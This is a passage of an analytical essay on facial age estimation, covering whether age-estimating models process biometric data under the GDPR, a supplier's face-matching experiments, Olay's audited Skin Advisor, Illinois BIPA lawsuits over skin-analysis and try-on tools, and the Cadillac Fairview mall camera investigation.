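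The board draws the line at recognising a person. If the shop stores templates so that it can show a returning customer more advertisements, Article 9 applies from the start, even if the shop does not know the customer's name. Regulators in Canada and Australia have found systems that crossed this line, storing templates from cameras that also estimated customers' ages.

The tension Marshalkin sees between this passage and the board's later guidelines on police facial recognition is smaller than he suggests. The guidelines treat biometric data as special category data whether it is used for authentication or identification. But authentication means checking that a person is who they claim to be, which still involves matching one face to another, and an age estimator does not match faces.

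The purpose argument is enough to rule out Article 9, but the rest of the GDPR still protects the shop's customers in the board's example, who never agreed to have their ages estimated. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, rejected age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops as neither necessary nor proportionate, without deciding whether they used biometric data.

### The argument from capability

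The opposing argument starts from Article 4(14), which concerns what the data makes possible:

1. Data is biometric if it results from technical processing of a person's face and allows unique identification.
2. Whether it allows identification depends on the data, whatever the operator intends.
3. An age estimator turns a face into a list of numbers, and the list counts even if it exists only for an instant.
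4. That list allows unique identification.
5. An age estimator therefore processes biometric data.

The ICO endorsed the points about intention and duration in its 2024 guidance. Data can meet the definition if it makes identification possible, whatever the organisation intends, and the definition covers whatever the technical process produces, "regardless of how long it exists for". The test is this strict because the dangers of biometric data do not depend on why someone collected it. People cannot change their faces after a leak as they can change a password. A thief could also use the same face data to link a person's records across several databases, and can sometimes reconstruct a picture of the face from it.

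The same guidance makes it harder to prove that the list of numbers allows identification. For unique identification, the data must be able to single someone out "with accuracy" without help from other information, so a list that only narrows down the candidates would not be enough.

The ICO wrote this guidance for systems that recognise people and expressly excluded systems that classify them. It promised separate guidance on classification by the end of 2024. BABL AI's *ICO Unveils Guidance on Lawful Biometric Recognition*, published after a new UK data law took effect in June 2025, reports that the ICO had not finalised the classification guidance. The recognition guidance is under review because of that law, according to a notice on the ICO's *Biometric data guidance*. The ICO's *Age assurance for the Children's Code* (2024) offers only the general remark that some AI-driven methods use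 biometric data, which is often special category data.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in its 2023 *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information*, which defines biometric information as data that depicts or describes the body of an identified or identifiable person. An ordinary photograph of a face qualifies, so the smoker's selfie would be biometric information before any software analyzed it. Data derived from the photograph qualifies to the extent that someone could reasonably use it to identify her. The FTC also named software that infers age among the technologies it had in mind, and stressed that its definition is not limited to identification.

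This is a statement of enforcement policy and is not legally binding. To win a case, the FTC must still prove that a company broke an existing law, usually the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Its priorities have also changed. In February 2026 it announced that it would not act against companies that collect children's data without parental consent solely to verify age, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won't Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026).

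Under Article 4(14), the dispute is about whether the numbers inside an age estimator can identify anyone, which researchers can test.

### Fourteen models and three matching tests

Marshalkin ran such a test. He works for the supplier Sumsub, and two of the 14 models he used are Sumsub products, as he discloses. Seven of the models estimate age, some of them along with sex or race. Three others estimate sex, emotion and whether a real person is in front of the camera. Three are general image models, and the last is ArcFace, a face recognition model he used as the standard of comparison.

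A neural network works in layers, each passing a new set of numbers to the next. Marshalkin took the numbers from successive layers, averaged them over the picture and measured how similar the results were for two photographs. If two pictures of one person reliably gave more similar numbers than pictures of two different people, those numbers could be used to recognise faces. He reports each model's best layer, which favours the conclusion that the models can recognise faces.

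He used three standard collections of paired photographs. The easiest, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has 6,000 pairs of ordinary pictures of public figures, half of them showing the same person twice. AgeDB-30 shows people at ages decades apart, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile.

Matching software makes a false match when it accepts pictures of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it rejects two pictures of the same person. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so each rate means little without the other. Marshalkin therefore set each model's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 1% of the different-person pairs, then counted how many same-person pairs it rejected.

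A model that captured no information about identity would accept 1% of genuine pairs, the same share as for pairs of different people, and miss the other 99%. A miss rate of 99% is therefore chance level, and 0% is perfect matching. The table gives the miss rates for five of the models. Where there are two figures, the second comes from a later experiment in which Marshalkin added a layer trained to tell people apart.

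| Model | Ordinary pictures | Decades apart | Front and profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 0.23% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Perception Encoder (general images) | 21% → 3% | 98% → 73% | 80% → 33% |
| Sumsub's age estimator | 27% → 2% | 97% → 67% | 80% → 28% |
| FairFace (age, sex and race) | 57% → 20% | 98% → 97% | 82% → 74% |
| SSR-Net (age) | 95% → 81% | 98% → 98% | 97% → 96% |

Before the extra training, Sumsub's estimator matched faces better than the other six age estimators. On the ordinary pictures, it missed about 800 of the 3,000 genuine pairs, while the others missed between 57% and 95%. ArcFace, a face recognition model, missed about seven pairs.

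Marshalkin compares these results with official requirements for face matching. US government guidelines for confirming identity online allow at most one false match in 10,000 and recommend missing fewer than 5% of genuine pairs, while the EU's border system allows one false match in 2,000 and requires a miss rate below 1%. At one false match in 10,000, the age estimators missed between 64% and nearly all of the genuine pairs on the ordinary pictures. He concludes that age estimation models cannot identify individuals and perform "at or near chance".

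That description fits SSR-Net but not Sumsub's model. At a setting where random guessing would find 1% of the pairs of photos of the same person, Sumsub's model found 73%. Its numbers therefore contain considerable information about who is in the picture, though far less than ArcFace's.

Whether that is enough to identify someone depends on how many people are in the search. If a website compared the smoker's new selfie with those of all its million users, at a false match rate of 1%, the search would return about 10,000 strangers, and would also return the smoker about three times in four. In a group of 30 people, the same search would return less than one stranger on average. Marshalkin argues that small groups do not count, because the operator would be relying on outside knowledge of who is in the group, and the ICO's definition excludes such knowledge. This reading is reasonable, although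 the ICO has not applied it to an age estimator.

The official requirements are also a debatable standard. Governments wrote them for systems that control access to borders and benefit accounts, where a mistake can let in an impostor. A model that fails them is unfit for passport control, but it might still single people out "with accuracy" in the ICO's sense, for which the ICO has not set a numerical threshold.

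The harder collections support Marshalkin's case, as every age estimator missed at least 96% of the pairs taken decades apart. But this is expected, because an age estimator is supposed to produce different numbers for the same face at 25 and at 55. Linking the smoker's selfies from Monday and Friday would be easier for a website, and probably more like matching the ordinary pictures.

### What the retraining result means

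In his other experiment, Marshalkin kept each model's values fixed and trained only a small component added to its last layer. He trained it on a large set of faces labelled by identity, which the developers of the ArcFace model had also used. The miss rate of Sumsub's estimator on the ordinary pictures fell from 27% to about 2%.

Since the estimator had not changed, the information needed to recognise those people must already have been in its numbers, though simple averaging had hidden much of it. Marshalkin stresses that the retrained model still missed 67% of the pairs taken decades apart and, at the stricter setting of one false match in 10,000, 17% of the ordinary pairs. He describes the gains as modest, but that is hard to accept given a fall of more than nine tenths on what he treats as his main test.

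He has two answers to the objection that the numbers therefore "allow" identification. The first is that the retrained model is a new face recognition system, so it shows what information the estimator's numbers contain but not what the estimator does. The second is that a photograph contains even more information about identity, and anyone can run recognition software on it, yet Recital 51 keeps photographs outside the definition of biometric data until someone does. If the chance that somebody might later train a matcher were enough, every photograph of a face would be biometric data, and he knows of no regulator that takes this view.

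His own results strengthen the second answer. He also retrained a general image classifier, whose original task did not involve faces, and its miss rate on the ordinary pictures fell from 76% to 9%. That was lower than FairFace's rate, even though FairFace's developers had trained it on faces. A rule based on what retraining could extract would therefore cover almost any software that handles pictures of people.

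But the comparison with photographs is incomplete. Photographs are exempt because they have not yet undergone specific technical processing. The numbers inside an age estimator have, and the ICO gives the extraction of facial features as an example of such processing. The only open question is whether these numbers allow identification, which the exemption for photographs does not answer. The comparison with photographs also does not undermine the 73% that Sumsub's estimator found before any retraining, because that result required only comparing the numbers as they stood.

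The numbers add little danger while the selfie still exists, because someone who wanted to identify the smoker would get a far better result by running ArcFace on the selfie. The numbers matter more if a supplier deletes the selfie but keeps them, or if a phone analyses the selfie locally and sends the numbers to a server.

Marshalkin's conclusion holds for a weak estimator such as SSR-Net, which missed 81% of the ordinary pairs even after retraining. But his evidence shows that the best estimators can partly match faces, and the law does not say how much ability is enough. He deserves credit for publishing this, since the least convenient figures come from his employer's product.

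### Estimators built on face recognition models

Marshalkin limits his claim to the kinds of model he tested. He writes that an estimator built on a frozen face recognition network would retain identity "by construction", but that nobody uses such a model in deployed age estimation. He offers no survey of products to support this, and suppliers rarely publish how their models work.

SwinAge, the Aadhaar estimator that Athar and colleagues designed, is a model of this kind, and other developers have a reason to copy its design because it saves computing. Several suppliers of age estimation also sell face recognition, so they already have suitable networks.

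In such a system, the numbers that feed the age estimate are close to a face template. On the ICO's reading of Article 4(14), they would be biometric data even if the supplier discarded them at once and reported only "over 18". Article 9 would still not apply, because the purpose would be to estimate an age. Two websites could therefore show the smoker the same screen and reach the same estimate while only one of them processed biometric data, and she could not tell which.

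Marshalkin proposes that developers publish matching results for their age models and state which numbers the system stores and which it discards. A regulator could then tell a model like SSR-Net from one like SwinAge instead of relying on the supplier's description, as the ICO did with Yoti.

He also wants regulators to treat numbers that a system deletes within milliseconds differently from stored templates. He points to Clearview AI, which built a searchable database from billions of face pictures and was fined more than €90 million in Europe. He argues that the decisions to fine it established that stored face data used for identification is biometric, but did not cover data deleted at once.

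The distinction matters for risk because nobody can steal or search deleted numbers. It is less convincing as a definition because the ICO has written that the duration of processing is irrelevant. The ICO instead lets an operator use quick deletion as evidence that it keeps no more data than it needs.

Even a perfect test of whether software can match faces would do little to settle whether it uses biometric data under the other definitions. The AI Act's definition does not mention identification, so a supplier that showed its software could not match faces would still have to rely on the recital that refers back to the GDPR. The Illinois act's definition of a biometric identifier also does not require identification, so a supplier would have to persuade a court to read that requirement into the word "identifier".

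## Skin-age selfies in cosmetics marketing

Cosmetics companies use skin-age estimates from selfies to sell products. By early 2024, Neutrogena, L'Oréal, Cetaphil and Estée Lauder all had services that analysed a photograph and recommended the brand's own products, according to *Face-scanning AI apps are giving cosmetics companies deeper connections, and selling points* (Jones, 2024). Olay's Skin Advisor is unusually well documented because Olay hired outside auditors to examine it in 2021 and published a summary of their findings.

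### A customer's path through Olay Skin Advisor

Suppose the 45-year-old smoker opens Skin Advisor on her phone. Olay, a brand of the consumer goods group Procter & Gamble, presented the tool at a technology fair in Barcelona in 2017, and King (2017), in *Olay Skin Advisor Uses AI to Perfect Skin Care and Selfies*, described four steps:

1. She takes a selfie without make-up.
2. She answers questions about the products she uses now and what she wants from new ones, much as she would at a beauty counter.
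3. The software examines five parts of her face that Olay calls "aging zones": the forehead, the crow's feet, the skin under the eyes, the cheeks and the mouth. It tells her which is "best" and which could use "improvement".
4. She receives a list of recommended products, all of them Olay's.

The software also gives her a skin age of 52. NVIDIA's *New AI App Provides Personalized Skin Care Evaluation* explains that Olay's scientists trained a neural network on 50,000 selfies of Procter & Gamble employees and other people. The software looks for fine lines, wrinkles and dark spots and compares them with other people's skin. Her result means roughly that her skin resembles that of a typical 52-year-old in Olay's collection. If more people in the collection had smoked or worked outdoors, the same selfie might have given her a lower number.

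Neutrogena's Skin360 works much the same way, but scores skin health on six factors, including wrinkles, dark spots and smoothness. Neutrogena built it with Perfect Corp, a Taiwanese maker of virtual make-up software, and trained it on more than 10,000 face images. To check the scores, Neutrogena's own imaging scientists graded a sample of the images by hand on a scale that dermatologists use. Neutrogena told Jones that it found a "significant correlation" between the grades and the scores. This means that faces with worse grades tended to get worse scores, but it doesn't show how far off any one customer's score is likely to be.

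Olay was still using Skin Advisor in 2026. In a May press release, Olay (2026) described a pop-up "Skinsurance Office" in New York, where visitors used the tool to get product recommendations suited to their "skin goals". Olay presented the products as a long-term investment in how the buyer's skin will look.

### What the auditors found

The auditors came from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, author of a well-known book on harmful algorithms. They worked with Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that campaigns against bias in AI. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) summarises the work. The auditors interviewed Olay's staff and a varied group of users about how the tool could fail, then asked Olay to check its past results for the problems that worried people most.

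Olay commissioned the audit as part of an advertising campaign against biased algorithms, and Buolamwini was the campaign's spokesperson. Olay also ran the data analysis itself to answer the auditors' questions. Several of the figures are unflattering, which makes it less likely that Olay shaped them to look good.

Skin Advisor was most accurate for people in their thirties and much worse at both ends of the age range.

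| Age of user | Median error in skin age |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | about 7 years |
| 20 to 29 | under 3 years |
| 30 to 39 | under 1 year |
| 40 to 59 | under 3 years |
| Over 60 | about 7 years |

The average error also rose with darker skin, from about 1 year for the lightest skin to 1.3 years for medium-dark skin and 1.6 years for the darkest. ORCAA called these differences relatively small and thought the training pictures probably explained both them and the gaps between age groups. The two scales dermatologists mostly use to classify skin colour distinguish light skins more finely than dark ones, so a comparison that relied on them could miss differences between darker-skinned users.

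ORCAA's summary does not define error for skin-age estimates. If error means the difference from the user's chronological age, a tool with no error would tell each customer an age they already know.

The figure for people in their thirties is also surprisingly low. On good office photographs, one of the more accurate algorithms in NIST's tables was off by more than two years half the time for young adults. Skin Advisor is unlikely to have done twice as well on selfies. More likely, Olay let overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The figures would then show how far the tool's estimates for each group were too high or too low on average, and the typical error for an individual would be larger.

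If so, the seven-year errors at the ends of the range mean that the tool's estimates were consistently too high or consistently too low for teenagers, and likewise for people over 60. ORCAA does not say in which direction either group's estimates were off. Age estimates usually drift towards the average age of the training faces, which would make teenagers look older and people over 60 look younger. A 17-year-old might then be told that she has the skin of a 24-year-old.

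In Olay's past results, every user's best zone was either the crow's feet or the forehead, and every user's improvement zone was the mouth, the cheeks or the skin under the eyes. That left only six possible combinations. ORCAA suggested that the tool might not be picking up individual differences as Olay intended.

All the training pictures showed people labelled as women, and none showed visible facial hair. About 10% of users described themselves as men, so the tool's results for them were untested. ORCAA also warned against using the tool to see whether a cream was working, because lighting and camera angle affect the estimate, but some users told the auditors they would like to use it that way. Neutrogena promotes Skin360 as a way to follow one's complexion over time. ORCAA did not examine that tool, but it also works from selfies taken in whatever light the customer has.

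The auditors also found that people had to let Olay use their age, race, skin tone and pictures for internal research before they could use Skin Advisor. ORCAA judged Olay's data practices "sufficient", but some of the people it consulted thought users should be able to get a result without agreeing to this. Because anyone who refused could not use the service, it is doubtful that consent would count as freely given under the GDPR. Users who agreed gave up a good deal for what they received, since all they got from their pictures was a skin age and one of six combinations of zones.

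### What Olay promised

Olay responded to each finding, in most cases with a date:

- By December 2021 it would expand the training data, using pictures whose subjects had consented, and retrain the software. It expected this to even out the errors across ages and skin tones.
- By March 2022 it would rebuild the zones and check them against consumers' own views of their best and worst features.
- During 2022 it would adopt a "Consented Data Promise", an idea of Buolamwini's for a public commitment on how companies handle consumers' data.
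- It would add people of any gender, including those with facial hair, to the training pictures, though it gave no date.

Olay says on its campaign page that it has begun updating the data to include a wider range of ages and skin tones. AdExchanger's *Olay Launches Campaign To Elevate Diverse Female Coders And Fight Algorithmic Bias*, written around the time of the audit, also described the fixes as under way.

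The plan for the zones would change what the tool measures. If Olay counts a result as right when the customer agrees with it, the software learns to predict what she already thinks of her skin. She may welcome the advice more, but her agreement does not make the zones a scientific finding.

### Whether the score manipulates

Bijan Safai, who chairs the dermatology department at New York Medical College, told Jones that he saw Skin360 as primarily a sales tool. The ethical objection to such tools goes further:

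1. The seller designs the measure, and the customer cannot check it.
2. The result gives her a worry that she did not have, or makes an old one worse.
3. The remedy that the tool offers is the seller's own product.
4. A seller who uses an uncheckable measure to create a worry, and then sells the remedy, is manipulating the customer.
5. Tools that score skin in this way therefore manipulate their customers.

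The products marketed with skin-age selfies are the seller's own, and customers almost certainly cannot check their scores. Neutrogena compared its scores with a medical scale, but its own staff did the grading.

The claim about worry has less support. ORCAA's data analysis covered accuracy, not how people felt about their results. The tool's design is some evidence, because giving everyone an improvement zone means identifying a problem in every face, even those with little wrong. The skin-age estimate is different because it can also be flattering. Even an unbiased tool would alarm some people by chance if it were imprecise. If it missed by two years or more half the time, equally often in each direction, one customer in four would be told that her skin looked at least two years older than it does.

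Much therefore depends on the fourth premise and on what the seller intends. Companies can profit from the scores without inflating them, and nothing in the audit suggests that Olay inflated its scores. Critics can reply that intent matters little if a company presents a score as science while knowing it is rough. Defenders can point out that all advertising for wrinkle cream draws attention to wrinkles, and that a selfie tool's assessment is at least based on the customer's own face.

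Companies also reply that the tools are voluntary. Nobody needs a skin age, whereas people may have to pass an age check to use a website. However, choosing to use a tool means less if shoppers don't understand what they are agreeing to. Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant at Berkeley Research Group, argues in Personal Care Insights' *MAC lawsuit highlights privacy risks in AI beauty tools, says expert* that shoppers absorbed in choosing a product may not take in what a tool does with their data, even when the company tells them.

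ORCAA largely accepted the argument that little is at stake. Typical users treated Skin Advisor as fun, closer to a beauty quiz than to a doctor's advice, which limited the potential for serious harm to any one person. But ORCAA added that Olay presented the tool as scientific, which can mislead people in a way that an obvious quiz cannot. Safai also pointed to the medical risk that the software could mistake an infection for acne and recommend a product that may leave the customer worse off. Neutrogena tells customers that Skin360 does not replace a doctor.

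The companies' best reply is that the advice is useful. Frauke Neuser, a scientist at Olay, said in NVIDIA's account that a shopper may face fifty yards of facial products, and Olay reported that a third of women could not find what they wanted in the aisle. Desiree Dowe, who leads product innovation at Neutrogena's parent company, told Jones that Skin360 helps people build a routine and review it as their skin changes. Another dermatologist, Raj Chovatiya, liked the idea of matching people with products but called the tool partly a marketing strategy. He thought it worked best when patients took the list of products to a dermatologist.

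Helpful advice has to reflect the person who receives it, and the audit's findings are most damaging to the companies on this point. In 2021, Skin Advisor could give two customers with very different faces the same zones, and any personalization in the product list may have come more from the questionnaire than from the selfie. Customers know that a shop assistant recommends the brand she works for and can discount her advice, but it is harder to discount a number that seems to come from one's own face. The objection is therefore strongest where a company presents a weak measurement as a precise one, and it would be much weaker if the company published the margin of error next to the score.

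Companies would find skin-age selfies hardest to defend when the users are teenagers, who have the least use for anti-ageing products. Skin Advisor's error was about seven years for users under 20. If it tended to overestimate their ages, it would have wrongly told some of them that their skin was ageing early.

American advertising watchdogs have begun to look at skincare marketed to children, though not at skin-age tools. BBB National Programs' *NAD Digest 2025 Cosmetics* covers a case about the brand Bubble, which suggested in social media advertising that its cleansers, moisturisers and sunscreens were safe and effective for young girls. The reviewers accepted the evidence that the products were safe for under-13s, but found that it did not support the claims about effectiveness and recommended that Bubble drop them. None of these were anti-ageing products, so the case does not show whether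 a high skin-age estimate leads a teenager to buy a wrinkle serum. The distinction between safety and effectiveness would still apply to such a serum, which may be harmless to a 15-year-old without benefiting her.

### Written consent and damages in Illinois

No American court has ruled on the manipulation argument in the cases described here. The shoppers sued cosmetics companies over consent, under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers scans of face geometry. Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws.

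Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*, an analysis by an American law firm, sets out companies' duties under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Before collecting someone's biometric data, a company must tell the person in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will collect, store and use it, and must then obtain a signed written release. The company must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from the data. The law applies to companies based elsewhere if they collect data from people in Illinois.

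A person whose rights a company has violated can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, without proving any actual harm, such as a data leak. The total can be very large for a popular app. In December 2025 a federal appeals court let a suit over Amazon's virtual try-on tool go ahead on behalf of hundreds of thousands of users, as Maatman and Zmick (2025) report in *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*. One negligent violation for each of 100,000 users would come to $100 million.

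Until recently, damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) could multiply with the number of scans. Illinois amended the act in 2024 so that repeated collections from the same person by the same method count as one violation, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Seventh Circuit Rules BIPA Liability-Limiting Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied this limit to cases already pending. The judges treated the amendment as a change to the remedy because it altered the section on damages and left companies' duties unchanged, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

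The change matters a great deal to skincare apps because they encourage repeat use. Someone who scanned her face weekly for a year could have claimed up to $52,000 for negligence if each scan counted separately, but can now claim $1,000.

### Skin analysis and virtual try-on in court

Most of the lawsuits concern virtual try-on, in which software lays lipstick or glasses over a live picture of the shopper's face. Try-on software only needs to locate the face, while skin analysis scores it and recommends a treatment. Among the main cases, only the one about Skin360 concerns skin analysis.

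| Company | What the tool did | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrogena (Skin360) | Analysed skin | $4.7 million settlement; final approval hearing set for 17 December 2026 |
| MAC | Make-up try-on | Judge refused to dismiss the suit in June 2026; case continuing in July |
| Estée Lauder | Make-up try-on | Judge dismissed the suit in January 2024 |
| Dior | Sunglasses try-on | Judge dismissed the suit in February 2023 |
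| Gunnar Optiks | Glasses try-on | Appeals court revived the suit in July 2026 |
| Amazon | Try-on | Appeals court allowed a class action in December 2025 |

#### The health care exemption

BIPA does not cover information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" or information collected for health care treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of medical records. Eyewear and skincare companies have tried to use both parts of this exemption.

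In February 2023, Dior won dismissal of an Illinois class action over its virtual try-on tool. A shopper had used the tool on Dior's website to see how sunglasses would look on her, and she complained that the company had scanned her face without written consent. Bonner, Karasik and colleagues explain in *Dior Dismissed From Illinois BIPA Class Action Lawsuit Challenging Virtual Try-On Technology* that the judge considered the tool health care because it helps people buy sunglasses, which protect the eyes. That made the shopper a patient, even if she only wanted to look stylish.

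The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Applying BIPA's Health Care Exemption to Virtual Try-On Technologies* suggested that companies scanning faces for dermatology and skincare needs might be better placed to defend themselves under the exemption. Bonner and colleagues warned that a cosmetics company that defends its tool as health care may prompt regulators to ask whether it is selling drugs.

In August 2024 an Illinois appeals court rejected the reasoning in the Dior case when it decided *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks*, a case about a try-on tool for non-prescription glasses. The court held that a patient is someone waiting for or receiving care from a medical professional, and that the shoppers were not patients.

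Skin360 was the first of these tools to test whether the exemption covers skin analysis. Helene Melzer and three other Illinois residents said the tool had scanned their faces from side to side and captured more than 200 points on each without their informed consent. They also said Johnson & Johnson's consumer division, which then owned Neutrogena, had linked the scans to their names and dates of birth. The company replied that Skin360's users were patients because the tool assesses skin health and suggests ways to improve it.

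Judge Michael Shipp, of the federal court in New Jersey, disagreed on 7 March 2025 in *Melzer v. Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc* (Shipp, 2025). He followed the definition in *Marino* and noted that no medical professional took part in the assessment; the tool offered an AI "skin health coach" instead. Because it recommended only Neutrogena products, he found it "closer to a marketing and sales strategy" than to medical care. The company's argument was also hard to reconcile with its public statements that Skin360 was no substitute for a doctor.

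The two sides agreed in August 2025 to settle and filed the terms with the court on 17 February 2026. *Neutrogena owner agrees $4.7 million settlement over Skin360 biometric data privacy claims* (Barber, 2026) reports that the company, now called Kenvue, will pay $4.7 million. It must also delete the images from the period in dispute, keep asking users for written consent and maintain a written retention policy. Kenvue admits no liability, according to ID Tech Wire's *Kenvue Agrees to $4.7M BIPA Settlement Over Neutrogena Skin-Scanning App*.

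The settlement covers about 11,000 people who used any version of Skin360 in Illinois between 9 December 2019 and 5 May 2023. Divided equally, it comes to about $427 each before any legal costs, less than half of what a court could award for one negligent violation. Only people who file a claim get a share, so each of them may receive more. The settlement still needs court approval, and *Neutrogena Skin360 BIPA Settlement* (Levine, 2026) gives 25 November 2026 as the claim deadline and 17 December as the date of the final approval hearing.

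On 10 July 2026, in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, the Seventh Circuit narrowed the other part of the exemption, which concerns treatment under HIPAA. Gunnar had relied on that part in this new suit, and a lower court had dismissed the case. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the try-on feature seemed "aesthetic, not medical". Even if the glasses did relieve eye strain, Gunnar collected the face data to show shoppers how they would look. He added that the exemption seems to require a company to comply with HIPAA's own rules on consent and confidentiality. The court sent the case back for evidence and left open the possibility of Gunnar winning.

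These rulings leave the Dior decision with little support, although *Clements* did not overrule it, because Dior had relied on the words about patients. Skincare companies could still argue that using face data to assess the skin is closer to "treatment" than using it to preview glasses. This argument is untested, and Johnson & Johnson did not make it before Judge Shipp. A company that did would probably have to follow the privacy rules for medical records, which would be a heavy burden for a tool used to sell moisturiser.

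#### Whether the company could identify the shopper

Make-up companies have used a different defence, that BIPA covers only data that can identify someone. It worked for Estée Lauder in January 2024, when a federal judge in Chicago dismissed a suit over the company's try-on tool (Polowitz, 2024, *Not Enough in Estee Lauder BIPA Suit*). According to BeautyMatter's *MAC Cosmetics' Biometric Blind Spot* (2026), the plaintiff had not shown that the company could identify customers from their face scans.

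MAC, which Estée Lauder owns, tried the same defence and lost. Bloomberg Law's *M.A.C. Cosmetics Violates Illinois Biometric Law, Class Alleges* (2025) reports Fiza Javid's claim that a salesperson in a MAC shop near Chicago scanned her face so that she could try on lipstick and lipliner. On 4 June 2026 a federal judge agreed with MAC that she had to allege that it could identify her, but found that she had done so. The judge reasoned that MAC could plausibly link her scan to her customer account and had a commercial reason to. Personal Care Insights quotes the judge as saying that linking the two would let a retailer learn who had tried on which products and whether they bought them.

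The judge ruled only that Javid's claims were plausible enough to continue, not that MAC did anything wrong. Levine (2026) reported in *MAC Cosmetics Virtual Try-On BIPA Class Action* in July that the case was going ahead and that there was no money for shoppers to claim.

Under the GDPR, the ICO considers whether face data alone can single a person out, whereas the MAC judge also considered what else the company knew about its customer. On the judge's approach, two companies could run identical software and only one would be exposed to liability. A skin-age tool that shows its result on screen and keeps no customer account has a reasonable defence. Skin360 emailed its customers a report, and the plaintiffs said it also held their names and dates of birth, so Kenvue would have struggled to argue that it could not tell whose faces it had scanned.

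## Estimating the age of people who did not ask for it

People who use a skin-age app take the selfie themselves, but shopping centres, convenience stores and social networks have estimated the ages of people who never asked for it and mostly did not know it was happening. Landlords and advertisers do this to learn what kind of people pass a shop or look at a screen. Social networks do it to find children who have lied about their age.

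### The anonymity defence

Companies that sell software for measuring audiences describe it as anonymous. Digital Signage Today's *AI Audience Analytics for Digital Signage* (2026), from the trade press for advertising screens, promotes software that runs on the screen's own hardware. It counts viewers, measures how long they look and estimates their demographics, and it stores no images or personal data. The argument behind such claims runs as follows:

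1. The software does not find out who anyone is.
2. It deletes each image almost at once.
3. The operator keeps only ages, sexes and totals, which point to nobody.
4. The operator therefore collects no personal data and needs neither consent nor a notice.

Suppose the 45-year-old smoker uses a touch-screen map in a shopping centre to find a shoe shop. If the only record of her is that one more woman of about 50 used the map on Tuesday afternoon, nobody can use it to track her down. A shop assistant makes similar guesses about every customer. But shoppers cannot look inside the machine to check the claim that the operator keeps only totals, and operators often have not checked either.

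### The mall directories of Cadillac Fairview

Cadillac Fairview, one of the largest owners of shopping centres in North America, put this defence to regulators. Its touch-screen mall directories had cameras behind the glass, and between 31 May and 31 July 2018 its supplier, Mappedin, ran age-estimation software on the directories in 12 Canadian malls. The company called the software "Anonymous Video Analytics". Then a visitor to a Calgary mall posted a photograph on Reddit of a directory showing computer code that included the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated jointly, and their findings appear in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

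The software first located a face and took a picture of it. FaceNet, a program built for face recognition, then turned the picture into a face template, so that the directory could tell apart the people in front of it. The software also calculated how likely the person was to be a man or a woman, and to be in each of eight age groups. The groups had gaps between them. One ended at 43 and the next began at 48, so the smoker would not have fitted any of them.

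| What Cadillac Fairview told the commissioners | What they found |
|---|---|
| The software only detected faces | It also ran a face recognition program on each one |
| It created no images, except during testing | It held a photograph of each face for a few milliseconds |
| It kept only anonymous estimates of age and sex | The supplier had stored 5,061,324 face templates |
| It did not try to identify anyone | They found no evidence that it had |

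The templates were on a server that Mappedin had taken out of service but could easily restart. Mappedin had stored the estimated age and sex, the mall, the camera and the time with each template. It could not explain why, because the programmer responsible had left. The number of people affected is unknown, since anyone who stepped out of view and came back counted as a new face. Mappedin had also kept sixteen hour-long videos from a test in two malls, three of them with sound.

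Cadillac Fairview had hired an engineering professor, who concluded that the stored estimates were anonymous. His opinion relied on what the company gave him, which was parts of the program's code and some correspondence, whereas the commissioners examined the supplier's database.

The commissioners accepted the company's point that estimates of age and sex, on their own, would not be personal information, the Canadian term for personal data. The estimates became personal information here because Mappedin had stored them with a template, a place and a time, which together could have identified someone. But the commissioners also held that photographing a face collected personal information, however briefly the picture was kept. On that view, the company would have needed some form of consent even if its supplier had kept only totals.

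The dispute is therefore about whether holding a picture for a few milliseconds counts as collecting personal information. A company can fairly object that this rule puts a camera that deletes images at once under the same law as one that stores everything. Canadian law partly answers this objection by adjusting the form of consent to how sensitive the information is and what people would expect. The commissioners asked for the strictest form because the software made templates, and because people looking at a map don't expect it to analyse their faces.

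Cadillac Fairview argued that visitors had consented through its privacy policy, if consent was needed. The company mentioned cameras that might help it predict "demographic information about our visitors" about 2,300 words into the 5,000-word policy. Stickers on the mall doors gave "safety and security" as the only reason for filming. When investigators asked for the policy at the guest services desk of the Toronto Eaton Centre, the employee seemed confused and had no copy.

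The commissioners wanted express opt-in consent. They suggested that the directory, as soon as it detected a face, show a message that explained what the software did and let people refuse while still using the map. This has a small flaw, because a camera that detects a face has already taken a picture of it. A message that appeared at the first touch of the screen would avoid the problem.

The company rejected the findings and continued to deny that it had collected personal information. It had already switched the software off, and it deleted the templates, except any it needed for legal purposes. It promised "adequate consent" if it used the software again, but refused to commit to opt-in consent and called that recommendation speculative. The commissioners closed the case without a penalty.

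The company later got its best support from a court. Mach (2026) reports in *BCCA* that on 21 August 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal refused to let shoppers sue as a class. Justice Andrew Mayer wrote that it was "not apparent that any damage has been occasioned" by the company's conduct. According to the court, neither Cadillac Fairview nor its malls ever received or used the data.

Eight years after the pilot, nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. But the judges were deciding whether a class action was a suitable procedure, and they did not overturn the commissioners' view of consent. The shoppers had also failed to show that even two people could identify themselves as members of the class. The secrecy of the cameras probably made that harder, since people who did not know about a camera have little reason to remember standing in front of it.

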